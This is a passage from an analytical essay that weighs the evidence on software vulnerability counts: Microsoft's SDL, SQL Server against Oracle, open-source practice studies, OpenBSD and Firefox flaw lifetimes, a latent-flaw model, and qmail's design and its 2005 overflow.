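| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important bulletins | First 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Same | Critical or important bulletins | Described as first year, probably longer | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Same | Critical or important vulnerabilities | First year | Not given | Not given | 63% |
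| Same | Vulnerabilities | First two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| SQL Server 2000, around Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 15 months each side | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, around Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 21 months each side | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | Vulnerabilities | First year | 129 | 66 | 49% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Naraine gave no period for the 62 and 24 bulletins, but Lipner and Howard say their chart of the same comparison covers the year after release. If it does, Windows Server 2003 went from nine serious bulletins on day 320 to 24 on day 365, a rise of 15 in about six weeks. Microsoft issued only 45 bulletins for all its products in 2004. The chart therefore probably covers a longer period, perhaps most of the 23 months between the product's release in April 2003 and the paper's publication.

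If both rows count the same kind of bulletin, subtracting one from the other leaves 22 bulletins after the first 320 days for Windows 2000 and 15 for Windows Server 2003, only 32% fewer. The improvement therefore seems to have shrunk over time. The count over two and a half years also suggests this, although it includes vulnerabilities of every severity.

The invented example had the same pattern because testing removed the easy flaws that outsiders would otherwise have found first. But the researchers looking for flaws in Windows Server 2003 in its second and third years may also have known more about attacking Windows than those of 2001 did. If so, the later figures make Microsoft's new process look less effective than it was.

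### What else could explain the fall

Apart from the SDL, Windows Server 2003 benefited from reusing much of the code of Windows 2000, which outsiders had been attacking for three years. Microsoft had repaired the flaws they found, so the older parts of the new system would probably have had fewer flaws even without a security push. The new code could have added flaws, and the published counts don't separate these from flaws in the older code.

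The severity ratings may also be biased. Microsoft had no formal rating system when it released Windows 2000, so its staff rated the old bulletins afterwards, knowing which product each bulletin concerned and which result the company hoped for.

Some of the fall may also come from features that Microsoft switched off. Lipner and Howard say that the final review had a significant effect on the default settings of Windows Server 2003. IIS 6, the new version of the web server that Code Red had attacked, had only one bulletin in two years, for a component that Windows does not install by default. Switching a feature off protects customers who leave it off, but its flaws stay in the code and affect anyone who later switches it on. The change in defaults is therefore better evidence of fewer attacks than of fewer flaws. It may also lower the counts indirectly, if researchers spend less time on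 features that few customers use or if Microsoft rates flaws in them as less severe.

The number of bulletins is also a poor measure of the number of flaws, though for SQL Server it made the improvement look too small. David Litchfield, a researcher who had found many of the flaws, listed them individually in 2006. One bulletin from 2002 covers 15 of them, all under a single CVE number. His lists match Microsoft's counts of 13 bulletins before the service pack and 3 after it if we include four that he left out because they concerned a part of Windows. Those bulletins cover 45 flaws before the service pack and 5 after it, a fall of 89%, compared with a 77% fall in bulletins.

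But comparing one product before and after a security push can overstate the push's effect. Outsiders had just examined SQL Server thoroughly. Of the 59 flaws that Litchfield lists over six years, Microsoft fixed 37 between April and September 2002. Some decline was likely anyway, because researchers had already found the easier flaws and teams tend to hold a push when things are going badly.

Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims that the SDL improved security, since the samples were small and the periods short. They still concluded from Microsoft's experience that the SDL was effective. Their most useful evidence may be a comparison without numbers. While Microsoft was preparing Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, outside researchers kept reporting flaws in earlier versions. Microsoft's staff checked these reports against the changes they had already planned, and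 found that the changes would have eliminated a significant number of the flaws. The researchers didn't know about the planned changes, and Microsoft could not have chosen the changes to suit the reports because it had already planned them.

### SQL Server against Oracle

A comparison with a competitor's product can address one of these doubts, because if researchers everywhere had been finding fewer flaws, the competitor's count should have fallen too. Litchfield's *Which database is more secure?* (2006) compared SQL Server with Oracle's database, using flaws that outside researchers had reported and the vendors had fixed. iTnews' *Microsoft beats Oracle in security showdown* gives the totals as 59 for Microsoft and 233 for Oracle, but the flaws in Litchfield's appendices add up to 59 and 224. The table sorts these appendix flaws by year.

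| Year of fix | SQL Server | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 (last quarter) | 8 | 2 |
| 2001 | 5 | 9 |
| 2002 | 42 | 8 |
| 2003 | 3 | 18 |
| 2004 | 0 | 33 |
| 2005 | 1 | 67 |
| 2006 (to November) | 0 | 87 |

At the end of 2002, Oracle had the better record, with 19 flaws to SQL Server's 55. Over the next four years, Oracle had 205 and SQL Server had four. SQL Server 2005, one of the first products to go through the complete SDL, had no announced flaws in its first year.

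Litchfield called the SDL by far the most important reason. He argued that Microsoft applied what it learned from each flaw to its development process, while Oracle kept making the same basic mistakes and sometimes released fixes that showed it hadn't understood the problem.

The dates complicate his explanation, because SQL Server's count fell sharply in 2003, after the team's push but more than a year before Microsoft launched the SDL. If Microsoft's methods caused the drop, the push deserves most of the credit, and it was a late, intensive search of a product already on sale. This suggests that late work can have a lasting effect when a whole team does it with access to the source code and authority to change it. A penetration test by a few outside testers is a much smaller effort. By then, SQL Server 2000 was also receiving mostly fixes, so its programmers had fewer opportunities to add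 flaws.

Researchers may also have moved from one database to the other. Litchfield's firm, NGSSoftware, was waiting for Oracle to fix another 49 flaws in November 2006, so it had clearly been searching Oracle's software hard. Litchfield replied to this objection that he knew of several good researchers who were looking at SQL Server 2005, but he did not measure how much time anyone spent on either product.

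Litchfield's firm, NGSSoftware, had worked for Microsoft on the SDL, which immediately raised the question of his independence. Matthew Conover of the security company Symantec asked whether NGSSoftware had found flaws in private audits that Microsoft then fixed without a bulletin. Litchfield said it had not, and that both NGSSoftware and Microsoft needed people to see his firm as independent. His answer rules out one source of hidden fixes, but Microsoft's own staff could still have found and repaired flaws quietly.

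The totals also depend on which flaws Litchfield counted. He excluded five in Windows components that SQL Server uses. Three of these were fixed after 2002, and including them would raise Microsoft's later count from four to seven. For Oracle, he counted 28 flaws in a 2004 alert, although *The Database Hacker's Handbook* (Litchfield, Anley and colleagues, 2005) had put the number between 50 and 100. He may have left out flaws that affected Oracle's other products. None of these choices comes close to explaining the gap between four and 205.

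SQL Server's improvement did not protect customers who failed to install fixes. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. The worm reached 90% of vulnerable servers within ten minutes, according to Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*. In the comparison of bulletins before and after Service Pack 3, only one of the 13 "before" bulletins covers this flaw.

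### The record to 2010

In March 2011 Microsoft published a progress report on the SDL covering 2004 to 2010. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases First Ever Security Development Lifecycle Progress Report*, Microsoft concluded that secure development finds vulnerabilities earlier and offsets the cost of dealing with them at the end of a project or after an attack.

Much of the report dealt with exploit mitigations, which make flaws harder for attackers to use but don't remove them. Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP* describes that section. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the processor from running data as instructions, as the Multics hardware had done. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them.

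These mitigations can protect customers from flaws that no tester has found, but only in programs that use them. Microsoft surveyed 41 popular applications and found that 34% fully supported ASLR, 46% partly supported it and 20% did not support it at all. Every browser in the survey fully supported it, but only 30% of browser plug-ins did, and a weak plug-in can expose the browser that runs it.

A critic on a secure-coding mailing list objected that the number and types of flaws in Microsoft's products had not changed much over the years. Christey (2011), the catalogue maintainer quoted earlier, blamed part of that impression on Microsoft's vague advisories. Microsoft used the label "memory corruption" for many different errors, so readers assumed they were seeing the same old problem. He wrote that many of the newer flaws involved programs using data they had never initialised. This is consistent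 with programmers and tools removing familiar kinds of flaw while researchers moved on to less familiar ones, which could keep the total steady even as the code improved.

The security researcher Dan Kaminsky fuzzed several versions of Microsoft Office, a test that avoided the problem of changing search effort. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner says the test found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and seven potential ones in Office 2010, a fall of 94%. Because an outsider ran the test on products released seven years apart, it is better evidence of lasting improvement than the early bulletin counts.

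Even so, the SDL required Microsoft's teams to fuzz their own products, so we would expect the largest improvement in the flaws that fuzzing finds. The test can't show whether design errors declined as much. It also covers only software that customers install on their own machines, not the cloud services where Microsoft suffered a serious breach in 2023.

### Whether better practices go with fewer flaws elsewhere

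Microsoft is one company, and it changed many things at once. Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing thousands of open-source projects. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) examines packages of reusable code from npm and PyPI, the main public collections for JavaScript and Python.

Zahan and colleagues measured each project's practices with Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation. Scorecard looks for signs of up to 18 practices, such as code review and a published security policy, on the website where developers keep the project's code. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and calculates a weighted average. The researchers then counted the vulnerabilities that two public databases listed for each package.

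They expected packages with higher overall scores to have fewer vulnerabilities, but each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The relationship was weak, with the score explaining only 4% of the variation between packages. Models based on the individual practices did little better, and the three with any predictive power explained 9% to 12%.

These results do not show that good practices cause flaws. The packages in the study averaged 72 million downloads each over a year, and Zahan and colleagues suggest that popular packages attract both better practices and more people looking for flaws. *DCI* (2026), a paper proposing a new index of how far to trust open-source code, repeats this explanation without testing it. Code review may also uncover flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and a project may adopt a security policy because someone has just reported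 a flaw in it.

Zahan and colleagues also had scores for more than 950,000 packages but studied only the 2,422 with at least one listed vulnerability, so they couldn't detect whether good practices keep a package from having any. The timing doesn't match either, because the Scorecard scores covered the last 90 days of activity while the databases listed flaws from any year.

The databases also miss most flaws. Zahan and colleagues cite a test of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which researchers using five techniques found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the CVE catalogue listed 11.

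In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025), two members of the team, Zahan and Williams, examined a much larger sample of 146,951 npm projects, including those with no known vulnerabilities. They allowed for each project's age, size, downloads, number of contributors and reliance on other packages, and also compared otherwise similar projects with high and low scores. This time, higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities.

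They interpret their main estimate as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But the type of model they describe estimates proportional changes, so the same estimate would normally mean a fall of about 75% per point. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

The new study also measures something different, the number of known vulnerabilities that are still open, including those in other packages that a project relies on. A project can lower this number by installing updates promptly, however many flaws its own programmers write. Zahan and Williams describe the overall score as including a check for open vulnerabilities, so the score partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict.

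Other results were mixed. Projects with more code review had more open vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers found more. Among the about 22,000 projects with data on repair times, higher scores were associated with faster replacement of vulnerable components in a simple model. But in the comparison of similar projects, high scorers took about 75 days longer. Zahan and Williams observed every project at a single moment, so they could not tell whether good practices came before good results. They call for studies that follow projects over time.

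Neither study measures the effect of penetration testing, because Scorecard doesn't check for it. The most similar practice it checks for is fuzzing, which the 2022 study excluded because Scorecard could not score it for 16% of the packages.

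## How flaws build up and disappear as code ages

Other researchers have followed individual products for years, so we can check how long the effects of early security work last. One such product is OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They copied its original code from NetBSD in late 1996. Before releasing version 2.2, they audited the code extensively and fixed numerous vulnerabilities without announcing them.

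In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied the vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over the seven and a half years after the release of version 2.3 in May 1998, a period that covered 14 more versions. They started from version 2.3 because it was the first stable version whose vulnerabilities the developers documented consistently. They collected the vulnerabilities from OpenBSD's security page and four public databases, then read old source code to find the release in which each flaw first appeared. They call code and flaws that were already in version 2.3 "foundational".

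Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were foundational. Foundational code also made up at least 61% of the last version in the study, so old flaws predominated mainly because old code did. It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of the foundational flaws. Some of them may have entered the code after the audit, but the auditors had probably missed most of them. (In 2026 an AI model found a flaw in OpenBSD that was 27 years old.)

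Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models from reliability engineering and found one that fit the data. They used it to estimate that 68% of the foundational flaws had already been found, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

OpenBSD as a whole improved less. The totals below come from Ozment and Schechter's list of every flaw, which gives the version that introduced it and the version that was current when someone reported or repaired it.

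| Current version at report or repair | Foundational flaws | Newer flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| 3.0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3.1 to 3.7 | 29 | 31 | 60 |

Between the first seven versions and the last seven, the number of foundational flaws fell by 26, but the number of newer flaws rose by 13, so the total fell by only 18%.

Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were searching for flaws, so fading interest in OpenBSD could explain part of the fall in reported flaws. On the other hand, the developers had added protections that made some flaws less harmful, an improvement that a count of flaws doesn't capture.

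### OpenBSD to 2020, and Firefox

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study of OpenBSD to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of Firefox, from 2011 to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. They dated each flaw by finding the lines its fix changed and checking when a developer had last edited them before that.

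Shi and colleagues calculated the number of vulnerabilities per million lines for each release of OpenBSD and Firefox, both in all the code and in the new code alone. The overall figure fell almost continuously for OpenBSD, and Firefox followed a similar pattern. The figure for new code fluctuated in both products without settling at a lower level. They conclude that both products became more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

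The second conclusion is better supported than the first. People have had the least time to find flaws in the latest releases, so some of the overall decline is an illusion, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The same bias should have made new code look steadily safer, but no steady improvement appeared.

Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD, but it is far more widely used, and its maker pays researchers for the flaws they report.

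### How long a flaw lasts

A vulnerability's lifetime is the time from when the flaw enters the code to when it is fixed. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++.

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated when each flaw was introduced from the ages of the lines in and around its repair, because finding the exact change that introduced it is laborious. When they tested this method on 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced, it overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, so they reported only averages of at least 20 flaws. Dating each flaw by the newest line that its repair changed, which is close to what Shi and colleagues did, gave lifetimes almost a year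 too short on average.

The flaws' average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. Averages for individual projects ranged from about two years in Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, to about seven in OpenSSL and almost nine in the network tool Tcpdump. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which a flaw's chance of being found in the coming year is the same however long it has already survived. The fit was good up to about 5,000 days, which covered 98% of the flaws.

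These averages leave out flaws nobody has found yet. If some flaws are very hard to find, the true average is longer than four years, perhaps much longer.

### The stock of latent flaws

These results allow a simple estimate of how long the benefit of an audit at launch lasts. Let S be the number of latent flaws in a product, r the number of new flaws that developers add each year and L the average lifetime in years. If lifetimes are exponential, people find and repair a fraction 1/L of the stock each year. The stock therefore changes at the rate

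dS/dt = r − S/L.

It stops changing when repairs equal additions, that is, when S = rL. If the stock starts above or below that level, the difference D = S − rL changes at the rate −D/L, so it shrinks by a factor of e^(−t/L) after t years. With S0 flaws at launch, this gives

S(t) = rL + (S0 − rL)e^(−t/L).

Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year and a flaw lasts four years on average. The number of flaws then settles at 400. The table starts with 400 flaws at launch and compares an audit that removes half of them with a change in development that halves the number added each year.

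| | No change | Audit at launch | Half as many new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent flaws at launch | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| After 1 year | 400 | 244 | 356 |
| After 4 years | 400 | 326 | 274 |
| After 10 years | 400 | 384 | 216 |
| Flaws found in the first year | 100 | 56 | 94 |
| Flaws found in the tenth year | 100 | 95 | 55 |
| Flaws found over ten years | 1,000 | 816 | 684 |

The audit is much better for the first year. But after four years, the audited product has only 74 fewer flaws than it would have had without the audit, and after ten years only 16 fewer. Halving the number of new flaws does little at first, but from just under three years after launch it leaves fewer flaws than the audit does. Microsoft aimed to reduce new flaws through its development process, as did Android's developers when they switched to a safer programming language for new code.

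Still, people find 184 fewer flaws in the audited product over ten years, which means fewer emergency fixes and fewer openings for attackers. Most of this benefit comes in the early years.

Once the stock has settled, people find r flaws a year, whatever anyone did at launch and however hard they search. If the search becomes twice as effective, so that L falls from four years to two, people find about 179 flaws in the first year instead of 100. The yearly number then drifts back towards 100 while the stock falls towards 200, so a steady count can go with a large stock or a small one. Something similar may have happened to OpenSSL after Heartbleed, when the yearly count shot up and then returned to roughly its old level.

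The benefit of an audit lasts longer in projects where people find flaws slowly. The next table applies the formula to some of the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured.

| Project | Average lifetime (years) | Share of the audit's reduction left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1% |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 7% |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 12% |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 25% |
| Tcpdump | 8.7 | 32% |

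Other people would soon have found most of the flaws that an audit removed from Chromium, but many of those removed from Tcpdump would still have been there ten years later without the audit.

When software hardly changes, r is close to zero. If r is exactly zero, the number of flaws in both the audited and the unaudited product shrinks towards zero, but the audited product always has half as many. SQL Server 2000 was close to this case after its security push.

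### Do new flaws arrive at a steady rate?

The formula keeps r and L constant for ten years, but in OpenBSD r was erratic. Ozment and Schechter traced anywhere from zero to 14 flaws to each new version. The amount of new or altered code also varied, from about 0.3 million to 2.2 million lines, but they found no significant relationship between the amount of code and the number of flaws. Only eight versions were old enough to compare, so they could easily have missed one. Version 2.4 had the most flaws per new line, possibly because it introduced OpenSSL and other security code that attracts researchers.

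Erratic additions matter little over ten years if they average out, but a trend would matter. For example, if a growing company adds more code every year at the same quality, r rises and an early audit makes even less difference.

Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for such a trend indirectly, by measuring the average lifetime of the flaws repaired in each year. It rose by about 43 days per year. This could be because developers are adding fewer flaws, so those that remain to be found are mostly old, or because developers add flaws as fast as ever and the flaws get older along with the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues favour the second explanation because they would expect the first to change the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, which stayed exponential.

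This argument is weaker than it looks. If r falls by a constant 5% a year and a flaw's chance of being found stays the same, the ages of repaired flaws still settle into an exponential distribution, with an average of five years instead of four. Lifetimes can also rise because a project is young and hasn't had time to accumulate old flaws. In the example with 100 new flaws a year, if all the flaws at launch are new, the flaws repaired four years after launch are 2.5 years old on average, and those repaired ten years after launch are 3.7 years old. Rising lifetimes are therefore compatible with better programming, worse programming or no change.

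Alexopoulos and colleagues also found some evidence of progress. Repaired flaws were younger on average than the code as a whole, and in some projects, including Chromium, the gap was widening. They suggest that the oldest parts of these projects may be maturing, so people seldom find flaws there any more.

### Does the search stay constant?

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested the common expectation that fixes become rarer as a product's flaws run out. They found no evidence of a real decline in Mozilla's programs or in two Apache products, the web server httpd and the application server Tomcat. Mozilla's recorded fixes did fall by 93% after a peak in 2007, but probably because its developers had moved their work to another code repository.

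The formula predicts a flat rate of discovery once the stock of flaws has settled. But the rate could also stay flat if the stock shrank while people searched harder, and nobody recorded how much time they spent searching.

Better tools should shorten L, but even this effect is hard to detect. Modern fuzzing tools became widely used in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to raise the average lifetime for a while by turning up a batch of very old flaws, then lower it by catching new flaws quickly. They saw neither effect when they compared memory-related flaws in Linux, the natural targets of fuzzing, with other kinds. This may be partly because many of the bugs fuzzers find never receive a CVE number, and partly because testers keep inventing new ways to fuzz the same code. Two of the five longest-lived flaws whose origins people had traced were in Linux's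 USB drivers, where a fuzzer found them after around 13 years.

### The quiet period after a release

Search effort also seems to change in the months after a release. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular products and, for each, compared the wait for the first publicly reported vulnerability with the further wait for the second. If people found flaws at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time. If they found the easiest flaws first, it would usually be shorter.

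In 431 releases, or 62%, the wait from release to the discovery of the first flaw was longer than the wait from the first discovery to the second. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect. They attribute it to familiarity, because attackers need time to learn a new product and the first discovery makes the next one easier. That discovery may point to a similar mistake elsewhere, leave the finder with a useful tool or show other attackers that the product is weak.

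In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected an earlier version. People had missed it there, so it was probably not especially easy to find. A red team that examines only a release's new features would miss most of these flaws.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Many of the 700 releases share code with one another, so a single flaw can count as the first discovery in several of them. In about 21% of cases, a new release shipped with a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median wait fell to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the typical release had no honeymoon. The quiet period seems to be real for flaws that nobody knows about yet, but a vendor can lose it by shipping a known flaw.

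This makes it hard to judge a launch test by what happens next, because a product may have a quiet first few months with or without a red team. In the earlier worked example, which assumed that outsiders searched at a steady rate, the test was most valuable in the first weeks. But if outsiders are still learning the product then, they make fewer discoveries for the test to prevent.

Clark and colleagues also question Microsoft's claim that Windows Vista had far fewer vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows XP. They take Microsoft's figure for XP to cover Vista's first year, when XP was already six years old and familiar to attackers. By their count, XP had 28 vulnerabilities in its first year, compared with Vista's 66. Microsoft presented its figure as covering XP's own first year, so either one side misread the dates or the two sides used very different counting rules.

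The effect also undermines the common modeling assumption that each discovery of a flaw is independent of the others. Ozment, in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, calls most work on such models theoretically unsound, particularly because it makes this assumption. The stock formula makes it too, so it is better for comparing policies than for predicting how many flaws people will find in a given year.

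### Does finding flaws use them up?

The formula also assumes that every repair brings the code closer to having no flaws left. Eric Rescorla doubted that this happens fast enough to be useful. He presented his evidence in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* at a workshop in 2004 and published a journal version in 2005.

He tracked a single fixed version of each of four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), so new code could not add flaws. If repairs were reducing the number of flaws left, people should have found fewer over time. He found no statistically reliable decline in any of the four. He then grouped flaws from many products by the year in which they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

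When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 flaws, the number found did fall with age, and half of the flaws disappeared in about two and a half years. He thought this result exaggerated the decline because his data covered too short a period to include many old flaws. His fitted curve implied that flaws had an average lifetime of 48.6 months, almost the same as the four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues later found by a very different method.

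Rescorla's practical concern was the harm done by publishing flaws that many customers then take months to patch. Let p be the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw themselves. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public,

where C_private is the damage attackers do while only they know about the flaw, and C_public is the damage they do after it becomes public. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, p is tiny and publishing does more harm than good.

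This argument is much weaker against testing before release. If developers fix a flaw before anyone installs the product, customers never have to patch it and attackers can't exploit it. Rescorla noted that the balance changes when a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. But his doubt that finding flaws depletes the supply also applies to launch tests.

Ozment (2005) replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that Rescorla's database was not good enough to settle the question. Its dates for when flaws entered the code and when people found them were unreliable, and it left out many flaws from before September 1999. Rescorla had acknowledged most of these problems and asked for better data. Both men agreed that nobody had allowed for changes in search effort. An increase in effort could have hidden a decline in the number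 of remaining flaws in Rescorla's four systems.

Ozment dated the flaws in OpenBSD 2.2 more carefully and found two models that fitted the data, both implying that the supply of flaws was shrinking. He conceded that other models might fit equally well without implying this. The following year, he and Schechter confirmed the decline in a larger study, but found that it began later and was slower than he had first thought. The larger study is better evidence, though it covers a single system whose developers were unusually keen to find flaws.

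Ozment also challenged the idea that p, the chance of rediscovery, is tiny. In a rough analysis of Microsoft's patch announcements and other reports, he found that different people often discovered the same flaw within a fairly short time. Rescorla (2004) had already acknowledged in a mailing-list post about his paper that how often this happens was an open question.

Later evidence suggests that how long a flaw lasts depends on what kind it is. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes a press release from the research organisation RAND about zero-days that their finders had kept secret. These lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, and the chance that someone else would find a given one was about 5.7% a year. In the formula, an average lifetime of four years implies about a 22% chance of discovery each year. Flaws that people keep secret are probably harder to find than most, so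 a four-year average can include many flaws that last much longer.

How long a launch audit helps therefore depends on which flaws the auditors remove. If they remove mostly easy ones, as short tests tend to, the benefit fades faster than in the table, because outsiders would soon have found the same flaws. If they remove flaws like those in the RAND collection, the benefit could last well over a decade.

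## Design choices that prevent flaws: qmail and Android

Developers can also add fewer flaws by choosing a design or programming language that makes certain mistakes difficult. The mail server qmail had such a design from its first release in the 1990s. Google released Android, its phone operating system, in 2008 and began moving new code to safer languages about eleven years later. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much starting early matters.

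### How Bernstein designed qmail

A mail server accepts messages from the internet and delivers them to users, so any stranger can send it data. In 1995 the most popular mail server was Sendmail. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, began writing his own, qmail, that December because he was sick of Sendmail's security holes. Over the next two years, people announced 14 more holes in Sendmail, according to *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007).

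All of Sendmail ran as root, the account with complete control of a machine, so a small error anywhere in its 41,000 lines could give an attacker that control. *The qmail security guarantee* explains how Bernstein instead divided qmail into small programs. One receives mail from the network, another adds it to a queue, a third manages the queue and others deliver the messages. Only two of the programs run as root. The programs most exposed to outsiders run under separate accounts and don't trust one another's output.

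Bernstein also tried to write as little code as possible. When a user sets up mail forwarding, for example, Sendmail has to check whether that user may read the file of forwarding instructions and keep track of whose instructions they are. In qmail, a delivery program runs under the user's own account, so the operating system does both jobs. By mid-1998 qmail had 124,540 words of code, a little over half as many as Sendmail.

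Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote qmail, had little faith in C's standard library, so he wrote his own text-handling functions, which made buffer overflows easier to avoid. He knew of only four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, none of which he considered a security hole, while Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds for versions from the same period. The difference in size between the two programs accounts for only a factor of two in the number of bugs.

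In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in the latest version of qmail, such as a way for one user to take over another's account. He excluded flaws in the operating system and attacks that only overload the server. Nobody had collected the money by 2007, when he raised the offer to $1,000. By then more than a million mail servers ran qmail, so it was a worthwhile target. But $500 would hardly have tempted anyone who could profit from keeping a flaw secret, so the unclaimed reward is weaker evidence of qmail's security than the small number of known bugs.

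### Bernstein's verdict after ten years

In his retrospective, Bernstein names three ways to make software more secure: write fewer bugs per line, write fewer lines, and reduce the amount of trusted code. He defines trusted code as any code whose bugs could let an attacker break the user's security rules. He thought qmail had done well on the first two and failed on the third.

An attacker who took over the program that sends qmail's outgoing mail could read and alter all of that mail. This would seriously harm users even if the attacker never became root. Bernstein had once advertised the separate programs as a way to reduce trusted code, but he concluded that limiting each program's privileges had not helped qmail's security record at all, and that qmail was secure because it had very few bugs. The separation did help indirectly, since small programs that can't change one another's data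 give the programmer fewer chances to make a mistake.

He described a stricter arrangement that qmail lacked. For instance, a program that converts a compressed picture can run in a sandbox where it can only read that picture and write the converted one. An attacker who takes complete control of the program can produce a false picture, but could have done that by sending a different file, so bugs in the converter no longer affect security.

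Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objected that Bernstein compared qmail only with Sendmail and ignored newer mail servers such as Postfix, Exim and Courier. The objection is fair, because Sendmail's poor record makes almost any careful competitor look good. We can't tell from the comparison which of Bernstein's choices mattered or whether other designs would have done as well.

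### The overflow that needed too much memory

In May 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail. The important one was in how it stores text. qmail records the length of a text as a 32-bit number, which restarts from zero after about 4.29 billion (4 GB). When the text outgrows its space, qmail requests a new space one eighth larger than the text needs. If the text is almost 4 GB long, the new space should be about 4.5 GB, but the number restarts and qmail requests only about 0.5 GB. It then copies almost 4 GB of text into that space, overwriting the memory next to it.

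On the 32-bit computers common when Bernstein wrote qmail, a program could address at most 4 GB, so the text and its copy could not both fit. Computers with 64-bit processors removed that limit, but Bernstein still denied that the flaw was a security hole, arguing that "nobody gives gigabytes of memory" to each copy of qmail-smtpd, the program that receives mail from the network. In 2007 he called the flaw the closest qmail had come to a security hole. He acknowledged that the same unchecked sum could have been disastrous elsewhere, but he did not release a fix.

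Fifteen years after Guninski's report, researchers at the security company Qualys found the flaws again during an audit. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) confirms that Bernstein was right about qmail-smtpd, which Debian Linux limited to roughly 7 MB of memory. But qmail-local, the program that delivers mail to users, contains the same code, and every qmail package that Qualys examined limited memory for qmail-smtpd but not for qmail-local.

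The Qualys team sent a message with a header line of nearly 4 GB to a machine with 8 GB of memory. They could then run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts. Their method also bypassed address randomisation and the ban on running data as instructions, the two mitigations Microsoft had promoted.

Growth in hardware had therefore invalidated the assumption that memory would always be too scarce for a length to exceed 32 bits. The remaining safeguard was a memory limit that each administrator had to set, and qmail's packagers had set it for only one of the two programs. Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service with a limit of about 12 MB and recommended that others do the same. When Guninski asked whether the reward had been paid, Qualys said no, because Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts. Yet the reward covered running commands as another user,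 and the attack did this on a default installation.

The outcome also counts against Bernstein's claim that limited privileges achieved nothing. They kept the attacker from becoming root, although they didn't prevent the attack or protect users' mail. In Sendmail's old design, the same flaw would probably have given the attacker control of the whole machine.

A red team examining qmail before its release could have noticed the missing check, but could not have demonstrated an attack on the computers of the time, so the developers would have had good reason to give it a low priority. Bernstein had a second chance to fix the flaw when Guninski reported it, and by then it was close to exploitable. The main protection in the Qualys patch is a check of a few lines. An entry for the Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give for notable successes and failures, partly blames qmail's devoted fans,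 who insisted it was the most secure software ever. The entry is polemical, but a good security record can plausibly make people slower to believe a report of a flaw.

### What other people added to qmail

Bernstein released his last version of qmail, 1.03, in June 1998. Netqmail 1.05, a community version current in 2007, had only 371 more words of code, so it introduced almost no new flaws.

Users still wanted new features. In *Daniel Bernstein*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, TRS-80 (2007) complained that qmail's licence and lack of updates left people playing "patch roulette" to add things like encrypted mail connections. The security of these additions depended on whoever wrote them.

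Qualys found two flaws in one such addition, a program in Debian's package that checks whether an address exists. One let the researchers get their malicious address past the check, which they needed for the remote attack on Debian. The other let a local user find out whether files existed in private directories. It arose because the program ran as root while looking at users' files, which broke one of Bernstein's original rules. Both flaws were minor, but testing Bernstein's own release could not have found either.

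### Why Android left its old code in place

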